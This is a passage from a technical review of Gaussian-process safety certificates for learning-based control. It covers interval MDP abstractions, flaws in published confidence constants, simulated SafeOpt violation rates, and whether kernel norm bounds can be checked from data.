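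3. Choose an error limit ε and find the δ for which βσ equals ε. In each component, the posterior mean is then within ε of f throughout the cell with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Compare the image with every possible target cell q', allowing for an error of ε. Enlarging the image by ε has the same effect as moving the target's boundary by ε.

For n state components, write p = (1 − δ)ⁿ. The comparison gives one of three intervals.

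| Position of the image of q | Probability of moving from q to q' |
|---|---|
| Inside q', even after shrinking q' by ε on every side | p to 1 |
| Outside q', even after enlarging q' by ε on every side | 0 to 1 − p |
| Anything else | 0 to 1 |

A larger ε makes the error bound more likely to hold but leaves more pairs of cells in the last row. The 2020 case studies mostly used ε = 0.12 with cells 0.25 wide. Shrinking such a cell by ε on each side leaves a core 0.01 wide, and hardly any image fits into it. The safety results must therefore come mainly from the upper limits, which rule out cells far from the image, and from comparing the image with X as a whole. When Jackson and colleagues reduced ε, the guaranteed safety probability eventually fell to zero almost everywhere, because the error bound no longer held with a useful probability.

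The 2022 version sets ε separately for each pair of cells, to the largest error that would not change the comparison. In tests with 37 to 1,601 states, this gave narrower final intervals than using any single ε for all pairs.

Jackson, Frew and colleagues (2021), in *Strategy Synthesis for Partially-known Switched Stochastic Systems*, add process noise with a known distribution. They choose a limit η that each noise component respects with, for example, probability 0.99, and compare cells with a margin of ε + η. Their upper limits on transition probabilities are too small when the state has several components. With two components, the formula uses the chance that both exceed their noise limits (0.01%) instead of the chance that at least one does (about 2%), and it has the same error for the model errors. If every limit holds with probability 0.99, a cell beyond the margin gets an upper limit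 of 0.0002 instead of 0.039, which can greatly understate the danger of an obstacle in that cell.

Jiang, Zhao and Coogan (2022), in *Safe Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Planning via Interval MDP Abstraction*, calculate the effect of the noise more precisely. They integrate the noise density over the target cell twice, using the model errors that make reaching the cell most and least likely. If the noise is independent in each coordinate, symmetric and single-peaked, these errors put the predicted state closest to and farthest from the cell's centre, respectively.

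### A three-state model worked by hand

Suppose a cart is safe at positions between 0 and 2. Cell A runs from 0 to 1, cell B runs from 1 to 2, and U contains all other positions. The controller applies one input in A and another in B. The GP mean sends A to positions between 0.75 and 0.85, and B to positions between 1.65 and 1.75. The error bound is 0.05, so before noise the next position is between 0.7 and 0.9 if the cart starts in A, and between 1.6 and 1.8 if it starts in B.

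With process noise that is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, a cart with a predicted position of 0.7 ends up between 0.2 and 1.2, so it stays in A with probability 0.8. For a predicted position of 0.9, that probability is 0.6. The other limits follow in the same way.

| From | To A | To B | To U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6–0.8 | 0.2–0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.1–0.3 |

Interval value iteration turns these limits into a safety probability by working backwards from the end of the run. Let pₖ(q) be the lowest possible probability of staying safe for k steps from state q. With no steps left, p₀ is 1 for A and B and 0 for U. For longer runs,

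pₖ(q) = min Σ θ(q') pₖ₋₁(q'),

where the sum runs over the next states q', and the minimum is over all probability distributions θ that respect the intervals. One can think of an adversary who picks the worst θ at every step. Finding it is easy: give every next state its lower limit, then assign the remaining probability to the worst states first, up to their upper limits.

From A with two steps left, the probability of staying in A is at least 0.6 and the probability of moving to B is at least 0.2. The remaining 0.2 goes to B, the worse state, so p₂(A) = 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.7 = 0.88. Assigning the remainder to the best states instead gives the upper bound.

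| Steps | Safety from A | Safety from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.88 to 0.98 | 0.49 to 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.724 to 0.946 | 0.343 to 0.729 |

If the GP bound holds, a cart that starts in A stays safe for three steps with a probability between 0.724 and 0.946. With a perfect model, the range would still be 0.790 to 0.903, because the calculation treats all positions in a cell alike. The adversary may also pick a different model error each time the cart returns to the same position, although the true function cannot change. This makes the method conservative, as it does the ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues.

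When several actions are available, the 2020 and 2022 papers also minimise over the actions, so the lower bound holds for any controller. The 2021 paper instead looks for the controller with the highest lower bound. For tasks with several stages, it combines the IMDP with a small automaton that records how much of the task the machine has completed.

### Satisfied, violated or undecided

A cell satisfies a safety requirement if its lower bound is at least the required probability, and violates it if its upper bound is below that probability. Otherwise, the cell is undecided. For three steps from A, a requirement of 0.7 is satisfied, 0.95 is violated and 0.9 is undecided.

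In one of the 2022 case studies, a linear system had to reach a target region without first entering a forbidden one, with a probability of at least 95%. With 100 data points, Jackson and colleagues could decide whether some cells met this requirement. With 500 and 2,000 points, the decided regions grew towards those computed from the true dynamics, but more slowly each time. Some cells remained undecided even with the true dynamics, and resolving them requires smaller cells.

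Large cells cause particular trouble when the machine has to reach a target. Suppose a cart moves 0.3 to the right at every step, through a cell of width 1. It leaves the cell after at most four steps. But from some points in the cell, the cart is still inside after one step, so the adversary in the finite model can keep it there forever, and the lower bound on ever reaching the target is zero. With cells narrower than 0.3, the cart leaves in one step from every point.

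Over an unlimited time horizon, the iteration generally approaches its limit without reaching it in finitely many steps, although Jackson and colleagues state that it does. The computed safety probability starts at 1 and falls, so stopping early gives too high a value. If the system fails with probability 10⁻⁸ at each step, successive values differ by only about 10⁻⁸. A program that stops once changes fall below 10⁻⁶ would then return a probability close to 1 of staying safe forever, although the true probability is zero.

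### Where the GP's failure probability belongs

The 2020 and 2022 constructions multiply the probability that the error bound holds into every transition. With a single state component and δ = 0.01, the adversary can therefore send 1% of the probability to the unsafe state at every step, even if the system never leaves the safe set as long as the bound holds.

| Steps | δ in every transition | δ counted once |
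|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.99 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.99 |

Because f and the posterior stay the same throughout the run, the single δ of the uniform bound covers every step and is counted only once. Multiplying the confidence across steps would be right if the model's error were drawn afresh at each step, like process noise. The engineer builds the intervals as if the bound were certain, computes the safety probability, and reports that result with 99% confidence.

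In the three-state example, the cart stays safe for three steps with probability at least 0.724, at 99% confidence. Multiplying the two gives a single lower bound of 0.99 · 0.724 = 0.717. Applying δ at every transition instead gives 0.702, which is valid but unnecessarily pessimistic. Even when δ is applied only once, the confidence must cover every GP in the model, so four GPs (two state components for each of two actions) with δ = 0.01 each leave a confidence of 96%.

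The 2021 construction multiplies into every transition the probabilities that the model-error and process-noise limits hold. If there are two components and each limit holds with probability 0.99, the lower limit for one step is at most 0.961, and the safety bound over ten steps is at most 0.669. Only the noise should enter every transition, and counting the model error once instead would raise the ten-step figure to 0.818, with a confidence of 98%. Jiang and colleagues assume that the error bound always holds when building their intervals, which keeps δ out of the transitions.

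If δ is very small, multiplying the per-step probabilities lowers the guarantee only slightly over a finite run. Jackson and colleagues report that a switched system with two state components is certain to stay safe for 1,000 steps from some cells. Under their formula, even a 99% guarantee would require a δ of at most 0.000005 in each component. When the measurements are precise, a δ this small barely increases Chowdhury and Gopalan's β. With R = 0.01, lowering δ from 0.01 to 10⁻¹² adds less than 0.05 to β.

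Over an unlimited run, however, any positive δ brings the product to zero. The 2022 paper still shows cells from which the same type of system stays safe forever with probability at least 95%. Rounding or stopping the iteration early probably explains this result. Counting δ once would give a sound argument for it.

### Errors in β and in the norm bound

All three papers by Jackson and colleagues take β from Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem but multiply the whole expression by R/√λ. With the noise level of 0.01 in the 2020 and 2022 case studies and λ close to 1, this makes β about a hundred times too small. The factor cannot be right, because exact measurements would make β zero, and a single data point would then determine f everywhere. If the case studies used the printed formula, their error probabilities are invalid.

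Jackson and colleagues also offer a formula for the norm bound B, so that users need not guess it. It divides the largest absolute value of f on X by the square root of the smallest kernel value on X. The result can be smaller than the function's norm. For example, the rough function from the first section runs from 1 to −1 between 0 and 0.5, where the smallest kernel value is 0.88. The formula gives B = 1.06, but the function's norm is 4.13. The proof needs the difference between two matrices to be positive semidefinite, but it compares them entry by entry, which does not show this.

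No value of B would be large enough for the linear test systems, because a nonzero linear function, like the sine in the previous section, does not belong to the RKHS of the squared exponential kernel.

The finite-model construction does not require these constants. Jackson and colleagues point out that it works with any valid error bound, including the prior-based one of Lederer and colleagues. Tighter bounds, such as those of Reed and colleagues for noise with bounded support, would narrow the intervals.

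### Sampling where the intervals are wide

A fixed dataset may leave the important cells undecided. Jiang and colleagues therefore let the robot collect more data while it operates, using the IMDP to keep it safe:

1. Mark as failures all states from which the task cannot succeed, even with the most favourable probabilities.
2. Remove every action that could lead to a failure. If a state has no actions left, mark it as a failure too, and repeat until nothing changes.
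3. In what remains, find groups of states within which the robot can circulate forever. Among the groups that it is certain to reach, choose the one whose cells have the highest total kernel covariance with the goal cell, since measurements there should say most about the goal.
4. Circulate in that group for a fixed number of steps, update the GPs and recompute the intervals.

The loop ends when the lower bound on success reaches the required probability, the upper bound falls below it, or the loop reaches its maximum number of rounds.

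In simulation, a robot had to cross a sloping 5 × 5 area, divided into 25 cells of width 1, and reach a goal with probability 1 without entering hazard cells. The controller aims for the centre of a neighbouring cell and the noise never exceeds 0.2, so the robot is certain to land in the right cell once the error bound is 0.3 or less. With β = 2, this means σ ≤ 0.15, a third of its prior value, 0.45. At first the robot could safely use only the two left-hand columns. Over ten runs, it reached the required bound after an average of 15 rounds of 250 steps.

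These runs illustrate the procedure but do not certify the robot. Jiang and colleagues set β to 2 instead of computing it, estimated the largest error in each cell from 100 sample points, and used a sparse approximation to the GP without bounding its error. The true slope effect also came from the kernel used for learning, which made the test favourable to the method.

### Computing time and dimension

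All the case studies in the 2020 and 2022 papers have two state variables.

| Study | Cells or states | Data points | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues 2020, linear and nonlinear systems | 1,024 | 1,000 | not given |
| Jackson and colleagues 2022, linear system, coarse | 65 | 200 | 16 seconds |
| Jackson and colleagues 2022, linear system, fine | 1,601 | 200 | 8.4 minutes |
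| Jackson and colleagues 2022, nonlinear system | 16,384 | 2,000 | 91.2 hours |
| Jiang and colleagues 2022, robot on a slope | 25 | about 3,750 | 74 seconds |

Bounding the image and the error of each cell takes nearly all the computation time. For the 1,601-state model, this step took 482 seconds, computing the transition intervals took 20 seconds, and value iteration took 0.2 seconds. The time per cell rose from about 0.3 seconds with 200 data points to about 20 seconds with 2,000. More data can loosen the computed bounds, because each bound is a sum with one term per data point. The search must then split the cells further.

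The nonlinear system had 128 cells along each axis. The same resolution would need 2.1 million cells with three state variables and 268 million with four. At 20 seconds per cell, the computation would take about 16 months with three variables and 170 years with four. The cells can be split among several computers, but the number of possible transitions grows with the square of the number of cells, and a larger state space also needs more data.

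### Abstractions without Gaussian processes

Several groups have recently built interval models directly from observed transitions. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) requires only noisy observations of state, input and next state, and an upper bound on the system's Lipschitz constant. It doesn't use a GP, so it doesn't need a kernel or a norm bound.

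*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to higher dimensions, also without GPs. If each state variable has its own independent noise, the probability of moving to a cell is the product of one probability per variable. With 32 cells along each of four axes, an ordinary model may need about a million intervals for each cell and action, whereas the factored model needs 128. The overall failure probability is set once for the whole model and divided among the intervals, so having fewer intervals gives each one a larger share.

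The tests included a pendulum, a unicycle and a planar robot with four state variables. Compared with an ordinary IMDP built from the same data, the factored model used up to 23 times less memory and raised the guaranteed success probability by up to 25 percentage points. However, the method requires independent, identically distributed samples, so its guarantee does not cover data that a learning controller collects along its own trajectory.

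Separate intervals also discard information. Suppose a machine always has a probability of at least 0.2 of entering one of two neighbouring cells, but might miss either one. Each cell has a lower limit of zero, so the adversary can avoid both. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025), which does not use GPs, adds limits for such groups of cells, which rules out this impossible behaviour. The software tool *DARSY* (2026) learns models from data and offers a similar two-layer IMDP with an additional set of interval constraints.

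Other work improves the algorithms that analyse a finished model. In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, which also does not use GPs, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) call an IMDP stable if every possible transition has a lower limit above zero. The adversary can then make a transition unlikely but cannot remove it, which allows simpler and faster methods. The three-state example is stable, but the GP models of Jackson and colleagues generally are not, because most of their lower limits are zero.

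Bahmani and colleagues also address the stopping problem in value iteration. They compute lower and upper values together, but show that the upper value can get stuck at 1 while the lower one settles at 0.1. Multiplying the upper value by a factor slightly below 1 in each round makes the two values converge, but the result is slightly pessimistic. A second algorithm alternates between finding the worst transition probabilities and finding the best controller for them, and is exact apart from rounding. They ran both algorithms on stable models of a drone and a spacecraft, the largest with 14.9 million transitions.

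## Simulated tests of certificates with right and wrong constants

Many of the controllers described so far used β = 2 or a formula that makes β too small. Simulation can measure the effect by comparing the error band with a known true function in thousands of repeated runs.

Under a norm-based certificate with δ = 0.01, the band may miss any one function of norm at most B in about 100 of 10,000 data sets, give or take 10 by chance. If it misses one such function several hundred times, the certificate is wrong. Ten thousand runs without a miss show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.05%, but only for the function tested.

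### How often a band with β = 2 misses the function

In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions of norm 10 on the interval from 0 to 1, using a squared exponential kernel with lengthscale 0.14. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 random inputs, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. The regression used the right kernel and noise variance, so β was the only wrong constant. With β = 2, the band missed the function somewhere on a fine grid in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function. The self-normalised formula for δ = 0.01 gives a β of about 18 in this setting.

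The number of misses had a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. If every function had the same 27% chance of a miss, the standard deviation would be only about 45. The observed value is not far below the largest possible with this mean, about 4,450, which would require the band to miss some functions in every data set and the others in none. The mean and standard deviation together imply that the band missed at least 18 of the 100 functions in more than half of their data sets.

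The average of 27% is therefore a poor guide to any one function. An engineer has a single machine, for which the band may be almost always right or almost always wrong. Collecting the data again may not help, because much of the error can be bias, which new noise does not remove.

The preprint by Fiedler and colleagues gives the same counts for functions on the interval from −2 to 2, with data only between 0 and 1. If that was the actual set-up, many of the misses may have occurred far from the data.

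### Unsafe trials in SafeOpt

A band that misses the function does harm only if it leads the algorithm to try an unsafe setting, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt, which tries only settings that the band and a Lipschitz constant certify as safe. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average value and gave the algorithm a Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest slope they found. They counted a run as unsafe if the function's value fell below the threshold in any trial.

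They compared β = 2 with the self-normalised β for δ = 0.01, and called the second version Real-β-SafeOpt. This version combines a known algorithm with a known bound, but they knew of no earlier work that had tested the combination. The formula needs a determinant, which takes little computation for the few trials such applications allow.

| | β = 2 | Real-β, B = 2.5 | Real-β, B = 10 (true norm) | Real-β, B = 20 |
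|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe runs, average of 100 functions | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0 | 0 |
| Runs that never started | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% |
| Final performance (100% = optimum) | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% |

On the worst function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs were unsafe with β = 2. Understating the norm as 2.5 led to 1,338 unsafe runs, although δ = 0.01 allows only about 100. With the true norm, no run was unsafe on any of the functions.

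Fiedler and colleagues picked this function for its many violations, so its 28.62% failure rate is not typical for β = 2. Picking it is still a fair way to refute a certificate that must hold for every function. Chance cannot explain the result, because if all 100 functions had a true failure rate of 1%, the highest violation count among them would be around 125.

Averages can also make a certificate look more reliable than it is. Averaged over all functions, the certificate with B = 2.5 failed in 0.86% of runs, below the permitted 1%. A test based only on this average would have passed it, even though it failed in about one run in seven on one of the functions.

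An engineer could easily understate the norm in this way. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) cites an earlier observation that the norm of a fitted function underestimates the norm of the true one.

Overstating the norm is safe but prevents more runs from exploring. Even with the true norm, 30% of runs never started exploring, presumably because the band was too wide to certify any new setting. With twice the true norm, 68% never started. A run that tries nothing new cannot be unsafe, so part of the perfect safety record comes from inaction. Still, most runs with the true norm did explore and stayed safe.

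### The constants in published implementations

Fiedler and colleagues list the values of β that published work used in place of a proved one:

| β | Where it was used |
|---|---|
| 2 | Controller tuning for quadrotors (Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2016); exploration of finite Markov decision processes (Turchetta and colleagues, 2016) |
| 3 | Tracking control of Lagrangian systems (Helwa and colleagues, 2019); robot learning with a backup controller (Baumann and colleagues, 2021) |
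| 4 | Robot learning in higher dimensions (Sukhija and colleagues, 2023) |

To their knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants relied on a heuristic. The original 2015 paper does not report its exact settings, but they infer from its description that it also used one.

*Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* says that people use a constant β because the proved bounds are often too conservative and require a norm that engineers rarely know. It objects that nobody has shown how to derive such a constant from properties of the real system.

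Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners have reported success with these values in controller tuning and robot learning, and they accept that a constant β can be a useful heuristic. Their table gives this some support. With β = 2, about 96% of runs were safe on average, and the algorithm found better settings than with the proved β and the true norm. That may be good enough when a crash only means a failed trial.

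However, a few successful applications are weak evidence about the failure rate. If 3.95% of runs are unsafe, ten independent runs will all be safe with probability 67%. An engineer also cannot find a safe β by trial and error when every violation does damage, because the tuning trials could be unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt-type algorithms behave cautiously in practice but do not ensure hard safety constraints.

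### Wrong lengthscales

A bound with the correct formula for β can still fail if the kernel is wrong. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* tested this by rerunning its simulation of 50 functions of norm 2 with mismatched lengthscales. When the functions had lengthscale 0.5 and the regression used 0.2, the band always contained the function, as the paper's theory predicts when the regression lengthscale is too short.

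In the opposite case, where the functions had lengthscale 0.2 and the regression used 0.5, the band missed some functions at a rate above δ.

| δ | Average β | Functions with too many misses, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 4.16 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 4.41 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 4.64 | 13 |

More functions fail at small δ because the allowed miss rate falls by a factor of a thousand from the first row to the last, while β grows by only a fifth. In the last row, two misses in 10,000 data sets were enough to count as a failure, so chance may account for some of the 13 failures. An overly long lengthscale makes the band too narrow because it reduces σ between data points and lowers the log determinant, which lowers β. With the right kernel, β was 4.20 for δ = 0.1.

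The failures appeared only with test functions built by combining functions from an orthonormal basis of the RKHS. The usual method instead adds up kernel functions at random centres with random weights, then rescales the sum to the desired norm. The paper found no excess misses with functions of this kind, even with the wrong lengthscale. Functions built from the orthonormal basis have the same norm but make sharper turns. Testing with only the usual method would have made the wrong lengthscale seem harmless.

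The paper also tested its wider band for wrong kernels. This band contained every function in every run, but its average width was about 95. A function of norm 2 with this kernel always lies between −2 and 2, so the norm bound alone would have given a far narrower band.

Fiedler and colleagues found that a wrong lengthscale also makes SafeOpt unsafe. They used Matérn kernels and made the regression lengthscale four times too long, but computed β from the proved formula. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. An average cannot exceed the worst case, so at least one figure must be wrong, but both are far above the permitted 1%. Using a squared exponential kernel for Matérn functions made little difference to performance when the lengthscale was right.

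### Safe sets under a GP prior

Testing a prior-based certificate requires drawing many functions and counting failures among all of them. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* did this for a method that computes safe sets in continuous time. A state is safe if some choice of inputs keeps the machine out of the unsafe region for a fixed period.

The method gives each state a value, which is the smallest margin to the unsafe region along the best possible trajectory. It computes these values on a grid, working backwards from the end of the period. Each step uses the fastest rate at which an input can increase the value. This rate depends on the unknown dynamics, so the method uses the worst velocity inside an ellipsoid around the posterior mean, where β sets the ellipsoid's size. If every ellipsoid contains the true velocity, the computed values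 are never too high, so every state with a computed value of at least zero is safe.

The paper uses two methods to set β. The first is the Borell–TIS formula from the section on probabilities, which adds √(2 ln(1/δ)) to the expected largest error. The second is a quantile estimated from 1,000 functions drawn from the posterior. Each function's largest error, in posterior standard deviations, is computed over a grid of 15,129 state-input pairs, and for δ = 0.1, β is the 901st smallest of these errors. If the true function also follows the posterior, its largest error is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001 errors (the 1,000 sampled ones and its own), so it exceeds β with probability at most 10%.

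The test used a system with two state variables and one input, drawn from the prior, and 100 noise-free measurements of it. Another 10,000 functions were then drawn from the posterior to count how many stayed inside the ellipsoids everywhere on the grid. The table gives this count averaged over 100 repetitions, and the share of the true safe set that the method recovered for the original system.

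| Target | Borell–TIS: β | Coverage | Safe set recovered | Sampled quantile: β | Coverage | Safe set recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.48 | 0.997 | 69.8% | 4.26 | 0.500 | 78.8% |
| 0.9 | 6.45 | 1.000 | 63.0% | 4.73 | 0.900 | 74.6% |
| 0.99 | 7.33 | 1.000 | 54.5% | 5.32 | 0.990 | 70.9% |
| 0.999 | 8.02 | 1.000 | 48.7% | 5.63 | 0.999 | 68.3% |

For a target of 0.5, the Borell–TIS formula gave a coverage of 0.997. The formula allows the largest error to have a standard deviation of up to 1, but the actual value here was only 0.32, so the added term of 1.18 put β 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. The sampled quantile gave coverage within 0.001 of every target on average, but its guarantee covers only the grid points, while the Borell–TIS bound also covers the states and inputs between them.

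This accuracy confirms the calculation but is not evidence that the prior suits a real machine. The functions used to set β and those used to test it came from the same posterior, so the agreement was expected from the ranking argument.

A second test used a system with random polynomial dynamics, which were not drawn from the prior. With each of three kernels, the true function stayed within the bounds given by both values of β at all the points checked, and the computed set lay inside the true safe set. The margin was small for the Matérn kernel, with a largest error of 4.30 against a sampled quantile of 4.44. The test used only one system and one data set, and covered only 10,000 of the 100 million state-input pairs on the grid. The kernels had also been fitted to the same data, which the theorem does not allow for.

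### Functions from the kernel's own space

The tests of norm-based certificates all used functions from the RKHS of a known kernel. The experimenters set the norm and knew the noise level, and nearly all the functions had one input. Certificates with wrong constants failed even under these favourable conditions, so β = 2 and an understated norm are not safe in general. They may still be safe for a particular machine whose dynamics have a small norm.

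The successes are harder to transfer to a real machine. SafeOpt had no violations with B = 10 because the experimenters had generated functions of norm 10, but an engineer does not know the norm of the real dynamics. The dynamics may also lie outside the RKHS. Dry friction, for example, changes abruptly when a joint reverses direction, but every function in the RKHS of a squared exponential or Matérn kernel is continuous. Testing more random functions from the same space would not show how a certificate performs with such a jump.

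Even inside the space, a test samples only a few of the functions the theorem covers, and the generator may leave out the difficult ones. An engineer can make the test more demanding by adding functions from a physical simulator with friction and backlash, or by searching for functions that the band fails to contain. A failure would then rule out the chosen constants for dynamics of that kind, but the strength of the evidence from passing would still depend on how closely the simulator resembles the machine.

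## Whether the kernel and the norm bound can be checked from data

In simulation, SafeOpt became unsafe when the norm bound B was too small or the lengthscale too long. An engineer has to choose both without knowing the machine's dynamics. No finite number of measurements can confirm that a choice is right, although measurements can show that it is wrong.

### Data give only a lower limit on the norm

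Suppose first that the measurements have no noise. Among all functions in the RKHS that pass through the data, one has the smallest norm. Call it s. It is the posterior mean for λ = 0, and its norm is √(yᵀK⁻¹y). The difference g − s is zero at every data input, which makes it orthogonal to s, so

‖g‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖g − s‖².

The data determine the first term but put no upper bound on the second, which depends on g's values between the data points. The norm of s is therefore a lower bound on the norm of g, and new data can raise this bound but never lower it.

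In the one-observation example (y = 1 at x = 0, squared exponential kernel with lengthscale 1), s is k(x, 0), which has norm 1. The function k(x, 1) − 0.607k(x, 0) is zero at x = 0, so adding c times this function to s gives a sum that still fits the measurement. The squared norm of the sum is 1 + 0.632c². With c = −4.12, the sum is the function of norm 3.43 from the earlier sections. With c = −10 the norm is 8, and with c = −100 it is about 80.

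More measurements narrow the part of the function that can go undetected between them, but do not rule it out. Suppose the function is measured at 0 and 0.5. A bump that vanishes at both points and has height 0.1 halfway between them has a norm of at least 2.3, and one of height 1 has a norm of at least 23. The data alone cannot rule out either bump, though an engineer who already knows that the norm bound B is 2 can rule out both.

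Noise weakens even the lower limit. If the measurement can be off by 0.1, g(0) may be 0.9, so the norm is only guaranteed to be at least 0.9. The norm of the posterior mean is also no longer a guaranteed lower limit. For example, if g is zero everywhere and noise produces a reading of 0.1, the posterior mean has norm 0.099, although g has norm 0.

### Engineering knowledge and generous guesses

Engineers often know how large a force can get or how quickly it can change. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the RKHS norm and found none that turns this knowledge into a value for B. Some formulas express the norm as the largest of infinitely many lower bounds, so using only some of those bounds gives a value that is too small. Others, like the Fourier integral from the first section, require knowing the whole function. The researchers conclude that, outside trivial cases, nobody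 can currently derive a numerical bound from realistic assumptions. The problem may have received little attention because most kernel learning theory only requires the norm to be finite.

A limit on a function's slope does not limit its norm, even though, with the kernel of the example, a function of norm B has a slope of at most B. The bump of height 1 and width 0.7 from the first section never has a slope above 0.87, but its norm is infinite.

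A very large B would be safe if we knew how large it had to be, but it can stop exploration. Suppose the function in the example must stay above zero and the measurement of 1 at x = 0 is exact. Then even the tightest possible bound certifies only inputs within roughly 1/B of x = 0 (the exact distance is √(−ln(1 − 1/B²))).

| Norm bound B | Certified distance from x = 0 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.25 |
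| 10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.05 |

If the candidate settings are 0.2 apart, a norm bound of B = 10 certifies no new setting, however many times the measurement is repeated. This happens even if the true function is k(x, 0), which is positive everywhere. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* describes a simulation in which guessing five times the true norm left the algorithm unable to certify any setting.

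### The lengthscale changes the space and the norm

A value of B can be interpreted only together with its kernel, because a function's norm depends on the kernel. For example, exp(−x²/2) has norm 1 under the squared exponential kernel with lengthscale 1, but its norm differs at other lengthscales.

| Lengthscale | Norm of the bump |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.66 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 1.4 | 1.89 |
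| 1.5 | infinite |

With a lengthscale of √2 or more, the bump is outside the RKHS, so no B is large enough. Shortening the lengthscale keeps the bump inside but increases its norm. Doubling the prior standard deviation halves every norm.

A function's RKHS norm also depends on the choice of kernel. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, list exact norms for several functions on the interval from −1 to 1. The norm of sin(2πx) is 4.5 under the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 and 21.2 with ν = 3/2. The function |x|, which has a kink at 0, has norm 1.53 under the first kernel and an infinite norm under the second.

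Fitting the lengthscale by maximising the marginal likelihood can make the GP's error bars far too small when there is little data. Suppose the readings at x = 0 and x = 0.5 are both 1, with λ = 0.01 and amplitude 1. The marginal likelihood then keeps rising as the lengthscale grows, and in the limit the GP predicts 0.995 with a standard deviation of 0.07 at every input. The smooth function from the first section, 0.53k(x, 0) + 0.53k(x, 0.5), also passes through both readings, but at x = 3 it equals 0.03, almost 14 standard deviations below the prediction.

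Fitting the kernel to the data also breaks a step in the proof of the self-normalised bound. That proof averages a gambler's fortune over many functions q, with weights set by the kernel. The average has an expected value of at most 1 only if those weights do not depend on the noise, but they do when the engineer chooses the kernel after seeing the noisy data. The fitted kernel also has a different norm, so the engineer needs a new norm bound B.

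Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause proposed a partial remedy in 2019 for optimisation without safety constraints. Their algorithm gradually shortens the lengthscale and raises the norm bound, so that the function space eventually contains the true function. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* points out that nobody can tell when the space has grown large enough, and a safety certificate has to hold from the first trial.

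Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, construct one error band that covers a range of hyperparameters. They put a prior on the hyperparameters and use the data to find a range that contains the true values with a chosen probability. For a squared exponential kernel with d inputs and lengthscales between ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, the posterior standard deviation is at most (ℓ₂/ℓ₁)^(d/2) times its value for the shortest lengthscale, ℓ₁, so a band computed with ℓ₁ can be widened to cover the others. The band must also allow for the change in the posterior mean with the lengthscale.

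For lengthscales between 0.5 and 2, this factor is 2 with one input and 8 with three. In the one-observation example, it gives a limit of 1.98 on σ at x = 1, although the largest σ for any lengthscale in that range is 0.99. The extra assumption is the prior on the hyperparameters. The likelihood of a single measurement does not depend on the lengthscale, so with only one measurement the range would come entirely from that prior.

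### Estimating the norm from random functions

An estimate of B from data needs some assumption about the hidden part g − s. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* fills it in with random functions. In each round of a SafeOpt-like algorithm, it estimates the norm as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 random functions that agree with the data up to the noise. Each is a sum of about 500 kernel functions. The ones centred at the data inputs get whatever weights the data require, and the rest get random centres and random weights between −1 and 1.
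2. Calculate the norm of each function and sort the norms.
3. Discard the r largest norms and return the largest that remains. The number r is the largest for which a binomial variable with 1,000 trials and success probability γ is at most r with probability no more than κ.

With the paper's settings, γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, the algorithm may discard nearly 80 norms. By the theorem, with at least 99% confidence over the random draws, the returned value is at least the true norm with probability at least 90%. A neural network supplies a second estimate, and the returned value may not be lower than this estimate, but the guarantee does not depend on the network.

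The theorem assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. The paper acknowledges that this amounts to a Bayesian prior, since the real function is fixed and nobody can sample from the process that produced it. The range of the weights and the number of centres take the place of B. Before any data are collected, 500 random weights between −1 and 1 give a root-mean-square norm of about 13, and doubling the range doubles the norm. As data accumulate, the random part contributes less and the estimate approaches the norm of s.

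In a test with 200 functions, the estimate was too low for two, well within the permitted 10%. The test was favourable because the true functions, like the random functions, were sums of kernel functions with random centres, and because the true functions had norms between 1 and 10, below the typical initial norm of the random functions.

The paper also claims that the guarantee holds for all rounds at once, but the proof has a gap. It keeps the smallest estimate so far, so one estimate that is too low spoils every later round. The proof applies the failure probability of one fixed round to the first round that fails, and nobody can fix that round in advance. Dividing γ among the rounds would repair the argument. (The printed algorithm keeps the largest estimate instead. A correct first estimate would then be enough for the whole run, but later data could never tighten it.)

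A separate problem is that the printed formula for the confidence multiplier β uses the noise level σ where the GP formulas use the noise variance σ². For σ = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and one measurement, this makes the noise term 0.37 instead of 4.3.

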